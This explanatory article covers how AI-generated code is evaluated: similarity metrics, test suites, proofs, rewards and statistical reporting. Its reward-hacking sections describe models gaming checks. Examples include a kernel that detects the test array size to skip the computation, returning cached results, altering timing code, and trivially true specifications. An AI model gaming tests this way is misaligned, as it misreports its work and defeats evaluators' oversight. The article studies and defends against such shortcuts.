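The next table shows how far each measure was from the label on average, where 0 is perfect. The 854 ordinary pairs come from CodeScore's test data.

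| Measure | Ordinary pairs | All of LoCaL | Small changes | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

All four measures did much worse on LoCaL. Scoring every pair 0 would have given an average error of about 0.23, far lower than any of theirs. CodeBERTScore looks good on the rewrites only because it gives nearly everything a high score, averaging 0.91 across LoCaL. CodeScore had the largest loss, even though its developers trained it to predict test results.

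These errors don't show how the measures perform on typical model output, because Dristi and Dwyer chose pairs whose appearance and behaviour diverge. Any text comparison will do badly on a set made up mostly of almost identical programs that behave differently. The benchmark shows that the measures follow appearance when it conflicts with behaviour, but it cannot show how often the two conflict.

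A second experiment supports the same conclusion without this problem. Dristi and Dwyer took 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing, so a measure of behaviour should give every pair the same score. Instead, the scores rose with textual and structural similarity, with rank correlations of 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

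Pairs that are too easy to tell apart distort the results in the other direction. CrystalBLEU's developers judged it by dividing its average score for equivalent programs by its average score for non-equivalent ones, so a higher ratio is better. They took their non-equivalent pairs from solutions to different problems, which have little in common beyond the language. Dristi and Dwyer repeated this method in Python and got a ratio of 8.60. When they replaced the non-equivalent programs with slightly altered copies, the ratio fell to 0.40, so the non-equivalent programs scored on average more than twice as high as the equivalent ones.

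Real candidates fall between these extremes, and better models probably move them towards the difficult one. A weak model's output often differs plainly from the reference, while a strong model that has learned the compiler's style is more likely to get a single constant or register wrong, as in several of the ARM examples. Similarity is then least informative for strong models, which most need careful evaluation.

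### Retraining CodeScore

Dristi and Dwyer also tried to correct CodeScore by retraining it. They kept the training set at 2,026 pairs and replaced a growing share of it with pairs from LoCaL. They tested the retrained metric on ordinary pairs and on LoCaL pairs from a source they had left out of training.

| Share of training from LoCaL | Error on held-out LoCaL pairs | Error on ordinary pairs |
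|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The error on LoCaL fell by about 85%, and most of the drop came from the first few hundred pairs. But the model may have learned just to give low scores to code that closely resembles the reference. That would work on LoCaL, where pairs that look almost identical usually behave differently and less similar pairs usually behave the same, but such a model would reject a candidate identical to the reference. The held-out pairs can't rule this out because they follow the same pattern.

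The results on ordinary pairs give little evidence that the metric became better at judging behaviour. The error on these pairs hardly changed, and at about 0.4 it was far higher than the original CodeScore's 0.08, probably because the retrained versions were trained on much less data. Dristi and Dwyer call the experiment exploratory. A more convincing test would add altered programs that look different and are wrong, and harmless edits that leave a program looking almost the same.

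### Agreement with human judgement

Similarity predicts what people think of code better than it predicts correct behaviour. Zhou and colleagues compared nine measures with developers' ratings of short Python snippets and, separately, with test results on HumanEval in four languages. The table gives rank correlations, which compare orderings instead of exact scores.

| Measure | With human ratings | With test results, by language |
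|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.54 | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.66 | 0.37 to 0.42 |

The two columns use different programs, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, every measure agreed better with the ratings than with the tests. CodeBLEU, which was designed for code, predicted test results less well than plain BLEU in all four languages.

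The ratings come from *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022), in which developers rated how helpful each snippet was for solving the problem. A person reading code can miss a swapped operand just as BLEU does, so agreement with readers is weak evidence about behaviour. The paper also cites a study of code migration, which is closer to translation, where BLEU had a correlation of 0.583 with human assessment. Its researchers considered this weak and proposed RUBY instead.

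### Ranking whole systems

A measure can be poor at predicting whether a single program is correct and still rank models fairly well, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) tested ten models on two sets of Python problems. For individual programs, CodeBERTScore had a correlation of only 0.16 with passing the tests. But on HumanEval, average BLEU ranked the ten models in the same order as their pass rates, except that DeepSeekCoder and GPT-3.5 Turbo swapped places.

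This ranking was easy because the pass rates ranged from 2% to 67%. On the other set, MBPP, some rankings were seriously wrong. BLEU placed CodeQwen, which solved 62% of the problems, above GPT-4, which solved 80%. CodeBERTScore placed CodeGemma, which solved 49%, last, below WizardCoder, which solved 1%. Averaging can't remove a difference in style that runs through all of a model's output.

Evtikhiev and colleagues examined how large a gap between two models' scores must be to show reliably which model people would prefer. They had too few real models, so they created artificial ones by replacing some of a model's answers with answers that developers had rated higher or lower. For Python one-liners, a gap of less than 5 points out of 100 was too small on any of the six measures they used. For longer classes with a rigid structure, the threshold was 2 points. They recommended ChrF, which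 compares short runs of characters, over BLEU and CodeBLEU.

Those thresholds concern human preference, but a small difference in score can also accompany a large difference in correctness. When Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle trained a model on half as much data, its BLEU on the 64 functions fell only from 78.0 to 76.8, while the number of correct functions fell by almost a third, from 19 to 13.

### Credit for nearly correct code

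Tests can fail to show that a candidate is almost right. Of the 43 functions that Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle's best model got wrong, 42 passed no tests, so even the share of tests passed could not distinguish a near miss from nonsense, though BLEU could at least roughly. Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for programming assistants, whose users may benefit from an incomplete suggestion such as the first line of a loop.

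Naik found a rank correlation of 0.72 between CodeBERTScore and "editing effort", an estimate of the work a programmer would need to fix the code. Naik calculated that effort from the edit distance to the reference solution, without timing any programmers, so the correlation only shows that two similarity measures agree. CodeBERTScore was also no better at predicting correctness than the simpler edit similarity. Its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for edit similarity.

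Distance from the reference can also be a poor estimate of the work a repair would take. The candidate with 78 edits needs no repair. The ARM program that divides by 2 instead of 4 needs only one digit changed, but somebody first has to find the error among hundreds of instructions, and the similarity score doesn't show that there is one.

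## What happens when models are trained on these measures?

Developers can train a model on any measure a computer can calculate by using it as a *reward*. Training makes high-scoring output more common, which can improve the model but can also make the measure less informative.

Passing a test is good evidence of correctness only if most programs that pass are correct. This is usually true when the model hasn't been trained on the test. Training on the test rewards every program that passes, including wrong ones, so wrong programs can make up a growing share of the passes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

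The clearest examples involve GPU kernels, programs that run on graphics processors. In KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, the source program is a module written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model has to write a kernel that gives the same results faster. One module, ReLU, replaces every negative number in an array with 0. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had written a candidate that returned any array with the same dimensions as the test array unchanged. The test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so the candidate passed, and it ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

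A shortcut like this can dominate training. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels and gave each correct one this score:

score = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time)

An incorrect kernel scored 0. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 candidates per problem. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the average score for that problem's candidates from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Candidates that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

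Suppose 15 candidates are correct and as fast as PyTorch, so each scores 1.3, and the sixteenth is the ReLU shortcut, which scores 374.3. The average is 24.6. After the adjustment, the shortcut scores 3.9 and each correct candidate scores −0.26. Training on this group would make the model more likely to generate the shortcut and less likely to generate the correct candidates. Baronio and colleagues use rule-based checks to reject known shortcuts before scoring.

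### Training on reference outputs

Most models start with next-token training, which rewards resemblance to a reference output. LLM4Decompile's developers trained it this way. At each position, the model sees the input and the reference's earlier tokens, and training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log *P*(next reference token)

For `diff`, the function that returns *a* − *b*, suppose the model gives `%a` and `%b` a probability of 0.5 each as the first operand. With natural logarithms, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. An even split between `%r` and `%3` as the name of the result also adds 0.69, although the name has no effect on behaviour. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that a misplaced semicolon may add about as much to the loss as a harmless change of variable name.

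Only output identical to the reference earns full marks, so a wrong program can earn them only if the reference is wrong. Even compilers can produce wrong references. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used reference outputs from instcombine, the LLVM step that simplifies short instruction sequences. The paper reports that Alive2 quite commonly proves instcombine's output wrong, and such examples were kept out of the training data. Training on them would have rewarded the model for reproducing LLVM's bugs.

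### Rewarding code that compiles

SK2Decompile works in two phases. One model recovers a function's structure, with placeholders such as `func1` and `var1` for the names, and another replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. After next-token training, Tan and colleagues trained the structure model further with this reward:

- 0 if the code does not compile
- 1 + |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G* ∪ *R*| if it does

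*G* is the set of placeholders in the candidate, and *R* is the set in the reference. The fraction is therefore the number of placeholders they share divided by the number that appear in either. Here is how four versions of `diff` would score, written in C as `int func1(int var1, int var2)`:

| Body | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `return var1 - var2;` (the reference) | correct | 2 |
| `return var2 - var1;` | wrong | 2 |
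| `return 0;` | wrong | 2 |
| `int var3 = var1 - var2; return var3;` | correct | 1.75 |

Two wrong programs get the maximum score, and a correct one scores lower because it uses an extra variable. Tan and colleagues considered a reward based on tests but decided that writing tests and recreating real programs' environments would often be too complex and costly.

This reward involved no tests, but it still raised the structure model's test pass rate from 62.6% to 68.8% on HumanEval and from 47.3% to 57.1% on MBPP. A likely reason is that the model had already trained on about 5 million examples, so much of the code that failed to compile was probably close to correct.

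Baronio and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave credit for kernels that merely compiled or ran. Their model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Before training, only 11% of its attempts produced a correct kernel, even with eight rounds of revision, so compiling was probably much easier to learn than correctness.

Liu and colleagues point out that neither SK2Decompile's rewards nor LLM4Decompile's loss measures behaviour on new inputs. On four established sets of functions, 84% of SK2Decompile's disagreements with the original were not in the Hex-Rays output that it rewrites.

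### Rewarding code that passes tests

*AutoDecompiler* is a decompilation model whose developers did use tests. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) gives the main part of its reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Crashes or runs out of time | −0.6 |
| Gives a wrong output | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | 1 |

The total also includes smaller rewards for producing valid C-like code and for matching the reference's syntax tree and data flow, much as in CodeBLEU. A program that stores the expected answer to each test input would get the full 1 for passing, but the similarity terms would lower its total. They would penalise SK2Decompile's wrong version of `decode6` much less, because it passes all ten tests and closely resembles the original. If the tests for `diff` used only equal arguments, the version with swapped operands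 could get full marks on every term.

When Liu and colleagues tested AutoDecompiler on functions from GitHub, 7% of its output compiled and 2% agreed with the original on every input. These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the systems in the comparison also differ in size and training data.

A high pass rate can also depend on what the model receives. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model rewarded for passing tests and for speed. It passed the tests for 96.0% of programs, and its code ran 1.47 times as fast as GCC's `-O3` output on average. But its prompt included GCC's optimised assembly, and Fang and colleagues note that its accuracy fell to 0% without that assembly. Returning the assembly unchanged would normally pass every test, so the 96.0% mostly measures how often the model's edits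 didn't break working code.

### Shortcuts in GPU kernels

To catch candidates like the ReLU shortcut, Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the array's dimensions the same because the shortcut calls a correct kernel for any other size and would have passed tests with new dimensions. They tested seven models in May 2026. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had a kernel that passed the usual tests but failed a hidden one. On problems with a single operation, the hidden tests reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

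Some shortcuts still passed the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that passed and ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four as shortcuts. This count excludes any shortcuts that only one model flagged or that both missed.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, describes other shortcuts by coding agents and the changes its developers made in response:

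| Shortcut | Change to the check |
|---|---|
| Return a stored result from an earlier run | Repeat the correctness test with new inputs, and change the memory addresses between timed runs |
| Return an object that postpones the calculation | Accept only finished arrays |
| Do the work where the timer does not count it | Wait for all work to finish before stopping the timer |
| Alter the timing code | Confirm that the timing functions are unchanged |
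| Calculate at lower precision | Reduce the permitted error |

SOL-ExecBench also uses a language model to review submitted code, and people check any kernel that may become a new baseline. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timing and accuracy programs in separate processes, where the kernel cannot alter them. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such protections in its specification instead of leaving them to a later review.

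Some shortcuts preserve behaviour, such as calling the original PyTorch function, and fail only because the task was to write a new kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) reports that its checks stopped 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per problem and 30 when they had five, including candidates that called the function they were meant to replace. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of shortcut that appeared in training. In one, PyTorch does the calculation and the new kernel only copies the result.

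Comparing outputs cannot detect such candidates, so evaluators also check how the code runs. The training system in *Dr. Kernel* (2026) records which kernels run and marks a candidate incorrect if none of its own kernels run. A kernel that only copies a result would still satisfy this rule. *MusaCoder* (2026) records this kind of fallback separately from wrong answers.

In three KernelBench problems, a candidate can skip the whole computation and still be equivalent to the source program. In one, the source program finds the largest value in each row, then subtracts the average of that single value, which always leaves 0. A candidate that returns zeros is correct for every input and can appear 30 to 200 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues removed these problems because the flaw is in the benchmark.

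### Telling an exploit from an ordinary mistake

A candidate can pass the usual tests and fail the hidden ones without exploiting anything. GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel to normalise groups of numbers. It calculated the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic but can lose precision when the two quantities are close. The error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

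The code helps separate the two cases. The ReLU candidate checks for an array of exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test, but an array's size doesn't determine whether it contains negative numbers. The candidate also includes a correct kernel for other sizes, so the model could write one. The variance formula, by contrast, applies to every input, and programmers have an ordinary reason to use it because it needs fewer passes over the data.

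A check for particular dimensions is not enough evidence of an exploit, because programmers often write faster code for a known size. Two of the six kernels that both reviewing models flagged turned out to be legitimate for this reason.

An experiment can provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompts for the four confirmed shortcuts and had the models write new kernels. None of the shortcuts still worked. An ordinary mistake, such as the variance formula error, should be just as likely without those details.

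Whether the check was used in training also matters. SK2Decompile's rewards involved no tests, so the model could not have learned from them to exploit the ten tests for `decode6`. Its error is also unrelated to the range of inputs in those tests, so an ordinary mistake is the better explanation.

Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate. The code is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 used details of the test, but it doesn't show whether training on similar tests taught the model to do so.

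An evaluator can catch both kinds of error with more varied inputs, but a model that exploits the old tests may learn to exploit the new ones too. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed set of input changes and warn that models could anticipate them. A model that learns which hidden tests it failed could also adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

### Using proofs as rewards

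A reward based on proofs should be harder to earn with wrong code than one based on tests. Fang and colleagues used Alive2 to train Qwen-3B, a small model, to optimise LLVM IR. Their main reward for correctness is:

reward = *t*(1 + *a*(1 + *m*)) + *b*

Here *t* is 1 if the answer has the required format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 verifies it, and *m* is 1 if it exactly matches LLVM's output. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, *b*, is the BLEU score against LLVM's output. With example BLEU scores, three candidates would earn:

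| Candidate | *t* | *a* | *m* | *b* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to LLVM's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Verified but looks different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Wrong but looks similar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

BLEU gives the model some credit for getting closer to a correct answer, but it can't lift a wrong candidate above a verified one.

Fang and colleagues tested the model on 4,386 functions held out of training. Alive2 verified 73.2% of the model's answers before training, but most of these were copies of the input, which are always correct without being optimised. Only 16.4% of the answers were both verified and different from the input. An early trained version had a lower verified rate, 50.1%, but produced faster code because it attempted more changes.

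A later stage of training rewarded only answers that were both verified and estimated to be faster, so copies of the source program received no reward. In the final model, Alive2 verified about 90% of the answers, and only 1.5% of all answers were copies.

This is good evidence that the model learned to write correct optimisations for new functions. But the test functions came from the same LLVM and GCC test suites as the training data, and Alive2 provided both the reward and the final score. A program whose error appears only after more loop iterations than Alive2 checks could therefore receive the full reward in training and be scored as correct in testing. Fang and colleagues found a couple of wrong verdicts in their test set, probably for this reason. Running the optimised functions on separately generated inputs would give a more independent check.

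A proof is also a poor reward if the model can choose what to prove. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that writes specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. For `add`, a specification might require only that the result is an integer, which `sub` also satisfies. The developers added a reward based on the logical relationship between specifications. In translation, the evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing in advance the statement to be proved, which is that the candidate refines the source program.

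Partial credit can be a problem even when a verifier checks the code. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned some reward for code that built but failed verification. Its reward rose quickly, then showed signs of over-optimisation. The paper concludes that these rewards alone do not establish that the model got better at verification.

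### Using new inputs as rewards

Baronio and colleagues used randomised inputs to decide whether a kernel was correct. They trained a model on 180 KernelBench problems and tested it on 100 others, 80 of which they wrote themselves. The share of test problems with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, with 16 attempts per problem and eight rounds of revision in each attempt. The average success rate of a single attempt rose from 11% to 46%.

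The improvement therefore extended to new problems, but the final check was the same kind used in training. New random inputs don't necessarily test new behaviour. KernelBench's standard inputs, for example, all lie between 0 and 1, and no number of new samples from that range would expose the ReLU shortcut.

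## How should the measures be combined and reported?

Because no single measure is enough, evaluators often report several for the same system. Readers then need to know how the figures relate and what each is a percentage of.

### Nested rates

A candidate can pass the tests only if it links with the harness, and it can link only if it compiles. Kohli and colleagues compare decompilers using three similarly nested rates: the share of code that compiles on its own, the share that also compiles with the program that calls it, and the share that also passes the tests. Each rate can be no higher than the one before.

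When the rates share a denominator, subtracting each rate from the one before it shows where candidates fail. If 80 of 100 candidates compile, 70 link and 60 pass the tests, ten fail at linking and another ten run but fail the tests.

Compile and pass rates can be combined only if they describe the same candidates. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) studied models that turn machine code back into Dart source code. One experiment measured compile rates on 126 functions and test results on a separate set of 154. For one model, further training raised the compile rate from 25.1% to 41.1%, while the pass rate went from 3.9% to 3.1%. These figures can't show how many of the newly compiling programs were wrong, because nobody ran those programs on tests. A later experiment with a different system scored the same candidates on both measures,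 and 21% to 23% of those that compiled also passed.

### Two systems and two rankings

Suppose two systems each translate the same 100 programs. System A produces 80 candidates that compile, and 60 of them pass the tests. System B produces 50 that compile, and 45 of them pass.

| Rate | A | 95% interval | B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, out of all | 80% | 71–87% | 50% | 40–60% |
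| Passed, out of all | 60% | 50–69% | 45% | 36–55% |
| Passed, out of those that compiled | 75% | 65–83% | 90% | 79–96% |

System A has the higher share of correct translations among all 100 programs, but system B has the higher share among the candidates that compiled. The second row is the relevant one for someone who wants as many correct translations as possible. The third row shows how likely a candidate is to be correct once it has compiled, which matters if wrong code would do serious harm and the user has an alternative when the model fails. System A produces 15 more correct programs than B, but also 15 more that compile and are wrong.

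The third row does not show that B is the better translator, because the two percentages cover different programs. Suppose the results break down like this:

| Programs | A passed | B passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that both systems compiled | 45 | 45 |
| 30 that only A compiled | 15 | – |
| 20 that neither compiled | – | – |

The two systems perform equally well on the programs for which both generated code that compiled. System A has a lower pass rate among compiled candidates only because it also generated code that compiled for 30 harder programs.

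### Intervals and paired comparison

The 95% intervals show how much each rate could vary because of the programs the evaluator happened to choose. They use Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the denominator and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler formula *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives an interval of zero width when every candidate passes, which would wrongly suggest certainty.

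The intervals for A and B in the second row overlap, but this doesn't mean that the systems could be equally good. If the evaluator had tested them on two separate sets of 100 programs, the 15-point difference would have an interval of about 1 to 29 points, which excludes zero.

Because both systems translated the same programs, the evaluator can compare them more precisely program by program. Suppose 40 programs pass with both systems, 20 only with A, 5 only with B, and 35 with neither. Only the 25 programs on which the systems disagree are evidence of which is better. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then occur about 0.4% of the time. Pairing the results also narrows the interval for the difference, to about 6 to 24 percentage points.

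Testing both systems on the same programs narrows the interval for the difference between them, because programs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and the paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, the interval would be no narrower than if each system were tested on a separate set of programs.

In the Dart study, one model solved 19 of 154 tasks before further training and 25 after. It solved 11 tasks it had previously failed and failed 5 it had previously solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 21% of the time. Another model lost 22 tasks and gained none, which would be very unlikely by chance.

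A large number of candidates can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten candidates for each of 154 tasks make 1,540 candidates, but those for the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kohli and colleagues tested decompilers on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 functions in 90 ways. A confidence interval that treated these samples as independent would be much too narrow. One solution is to draw functions at random with replacement, keeping all the samples from each function together, and recalculate the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the 95% confidence interval.

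### When the denominator changes the finding

*Does Representation Matter?* (Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, workshop paper, February 2026) tested whether models decompile better from a higher-level input. Binary Ninja, a conventional decompiler, converts machine code into three intermediate representations (IRs) in turn, and the highest has loops and function calls much like those in C. The researchers gave five models either the assembly or one of the IRs for 306 ExeBench functions, with ten attempts each.

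They concluded that higher-level IR produces code that compiles less often but is correct more often, especially with smaller models. The next table gives the percentages for assembly and for the highest-level IR. The last column shows the percentage of compiled candidates that passed.

| Model | Compiled | Passed, out of all | Passed, out of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.4 → 71.6 | 13.7 → 32.8 | 15.3 → 45.8 |
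| GPT-4.1 nano | 81.3 → 77.5 | 13.7 → 44.1 | 16.9 → 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 93.7 → 86.0 | 57.0 → 56.9 | 60.8 → 66.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.9 → 96.2 | 65.3 → 63.7 | 68.1 → 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.5 → 90.7 | 74.8 → 67.4 | 75.9 → 74.3 |

The conclusion clearly holds for the first two models. For Claude Haiku 3.5, whether it holds depends on the denominator, because the IR raised the pass rate among compiled candidates but left the total number of correct programs almost unchanged. The two largest models did slightly worse with the IR on both measures. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

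The paper's discussion mixes the two denominators. It compares GPT-4o mini's improvement from 15.3% to 45.8%, measured over compiled candidates only, with a fall from 74.8% to 67.4%, measured over all candidates. It also attributes that fall to GPT-4.1, although the results chart gives those figures for Claude Sonnet 4.

*HELIOS* (Achamyeleh, Thomare and Al Faruque, 2026) gave models a written description of a function's branches and loops along with Ghidra's output, which raised the compile rate far more than the pass rate. Gemini 2.0's compile rate rose from 45.0% to 85.2%. Even with an extra round of compiler feedback, the share of correct programs rose by at most 5.6 percentage points for any model. Most of the additional code that compiled was therefore still wrong, and the pass rate among compiled candidates probably fell even though more programs were correct.

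### Layering several measures

An optimiser needs at least three checks, because code can be valid and fast without being correct, like the version of `add` that always returns 0. *CIRBench* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines LLVM's verifier, an equivalence check and a speed measurement. The benchmark has 800 pieces of IR and four kinds of task: working out properties of the code, repairing invalid code, applying one named optimisation, and making the code faster by any means.

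Reporting only the best result or only the median would be misleading. In a test of six models, the best result ran 4.96 times as fast as LLVM's `-O3` output, but the median result was worse than the compiler's.

One very large result can make an average speedup misleading. *Beyond Pass-by-Pass Optimization* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its optimiser's output was verified as correct for 90.5% of 200 programs, with an average speedup of 2.66. But the optimiser beat `-O3` on only 37 of the 200, and on one of those by a factor of 272.6. In an arithmetic mean over 200 programs, that one result would add almost 1.4. A paper should therefore state the baseline and the type of average, and give the median or the number of programs that became faster.

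If an equivalence checker such as Alive2 returns no verdict, the evaluator should report this separately. Counting it as a failure penalises correct code that is hard to analyse, and leaving it out removes difficult programs from the denominator.

Kohli and colleagues chose seven measures for decompiled code: whether it compiles with its caller, whether it passes the tests, whether it matches the original machine code byte for byte, how readable it is, and how closely its text, syntax tree and data flow match those of the original source. The next table gives averages for the five systems that start from a conventional decompiler's output. The third column is the second divided by the first.

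| System | Compiled with caller | Passed | Passed, out of those | Data-flow match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 91% | 0.52 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 74% | 0.55 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 62% | 0.53 |
| LLM4Decompile | 42% | 26% | 62% | 0.53 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 83% | 0.53 |

The systems have nearly the same data-flow match scores, although one passes the tests more than twice as often as another. DeGPT has a higher pass rate than SK2Decompile among candidates that compile with their caller, but SK2Decompile produces more correct programs overall, which is the same reversal as in the invented example.

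The nested rates also showed that similar scores had different causes. Kohli and colleagues had a general-purpose model recover C++ and Fortran from machine code, with one round of compiler feedback. In each language, at least 94% of the output compiled, but only 12% of the C++ and 11% of the Fortran passed the tests. The test harness usually could not call the C++ function because its name, parameters or return type were wrong. Most of the Fortran ran but gave wrong results. Correcting the declarations might make some of the C++ pass, but the Fortran needs changes to its logic.

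For C++, these compile rates must be closer to the share that compiles on its own. The paper labels them as the share that compiles with the caller, but that can't be right if the harness could not call most of the functions.

### Clues that give away the answer

A decompilation test is meant to measure how well a model reads machine code, but the prompt may contain easier clues. The Dart study took its tasks from HumanEval, whose functions have descriptive names. Abualazm and colleagues removed the function and parameter names and related labels and file paths, but kept the types and the instructions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of ten candidates passed its tests.

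| Information given to the model | Tasks solved, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Machine code, types and names | 42 |
| Machine code and types | 7 |
| Types and names | 36 |

Without the names, the model solved 35 fewer tasks, although its compile rate rose from 77% to 85%. The last row is not an exact comparison because it comes from the underlying model without the extra training. Even so, a model given no machine code solved almost as many tasks as the trained decompiler.

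In another test, the researchers kept the names but gave the trained model the machine code of a different function. The model solved 42 tasks, compared with 37 in a matched run with the right code. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that the wrong code made the model solve fewer tasks.

These experiments used one random seed. Their prompts without names were also unlike those in the model's training, which may have made the score fall further. The experiments can't show whether the model remembered a known solution or worked one out from the name, but they do show that the original score was poor evidence that the model could read machine code. Abualazm and colleagues checked six published evaluation set-ups and found that none included a comparison without names or without machine code. Some test sets, such as HumanEval-Decompile, avoid the problem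 by calling every function `func0`.

Names are a normal part of C source, but a model compiling it could still infer a function's behaviour from its name instead of its code. An evaluator could check for this by giving a function called `add` a body that subtracts.

Tests can also leak into prompts. In earlier runs, Abualazm and colleagues' software copied test assertions into the prompts for all 154 tasks, including the complete set for 133 of them. When a prompt was too long, the software cut the assembly first and kept the tests. The researchers withdrew every result the leak could have affected.

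The original source code may also be in a model's training data. ExeBench is public and older than all the models that Kohli and colleagues tested. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues expect little effect on their results because they compiled the functions themselves, so the resulting assembly is unlikely to be in the training data. But the model's task is to write the source code, which may well be there. Rewritten programs like Kaizen's reduce this risk.

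### The choice of test functions

Evaluators often have to remove functions that don't work in their set-up, and the functions that remain may be unrepresentative. Kohli and colleagues started with 2,134 ExeBench functions and kept the 1,324 that compiled and passed their own tests on every processor and optimisation level in the study. These checks are necessary, but they are more likely to remove code that depends on a particular processor.

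The difficulty of the remaining functions strongly affects the score. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues chose functions with different numbers of branches, but branch count predicted success poorly. Halstead effort, which depends on the operators and operands in the code, predicted it much better. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 86% of the functions in the group with the lowest Halstead effort and 11% in the group with the highest.

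Kohli and colleagues used a related measure, Halstead difficulty, to choose their final 500 functions:

*D* = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands)

For example, `x = x + x * y` has three distinct operators and four operands, two of them distinct, so *D* = 3/2 × 4/2 = 3. The researchers selected functions across the range of *D* so that the many easy ones would not dominate. The average score therefore describes the selected functions rather than typical ExeBench functions.

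Excluding faulty tasks also changes the denominator. Of the 154 Dart tasks, 12 had reference solutions that failed their own tests, and four had defective instructions or tests. Three tasks had both problems, so 13 were faulty and 141 were sound. The model solved 42 tasks, which is 27.3% of the original set and 29.8% of the sound tasks.

### Variation between runs

In a separate experiment, Abualazm and colleagues ran one model five times on 174 Dart tasks, changing only the random seed. With ten candidates per task in each run, the model solved 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2 tasks. If two papers had each reported only one of these runs, one could have given the model a score three times as high as the other. The model solved 15 tasks in at least one run but only one task in all five, so a single run is weak evidence that a model can or cannot handle a particular kind of function.

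Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same output. In two runs with the same model, data and seed on different machines, 49 of 1,540 candidates compiled in one and 21 in the other. The researchers did not find the cause.

Training also involves chance. Abualazm and colleagues trained three models in the same way with different seeds, and the models solved 39, 37 and 44 of the 154 tasks. Repeated runs of one trained model can't measure this variation, so a claim about a training method needs several separately trained models.

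### What a report should state

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the evaluator observed, which inputs the programs ran on, what the denominator was, how many candidates the model wrote, and which compiler and settings the evaluator used. For system A, a report might state:

> We started with 120 C functions and excluded 20 whose results varied between runs. System A wrote one LLVM IR candidate for each of the remaining 100 and received no feedback. Clang 22 compiled 80 candidates for x86-64 with optimisation off, and all 80 linked with the harness. We ran each of these 80 on 1,000 fuzzer-generated inputs for which the source program's behaviour is defined, with a limit of two seconds per input. We compared return values, printed output, memory written and crashes. Sixty candidates matched the source on every input, which is 60% of the 100 functions (95% interval 50% to 69%).

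The evaluator should also publish the result, the candidate and the test inputs for each function. Other researchers can then recalculate the score with a different denominator, run new tests on the same code, or make a paired comparison with a newer system.
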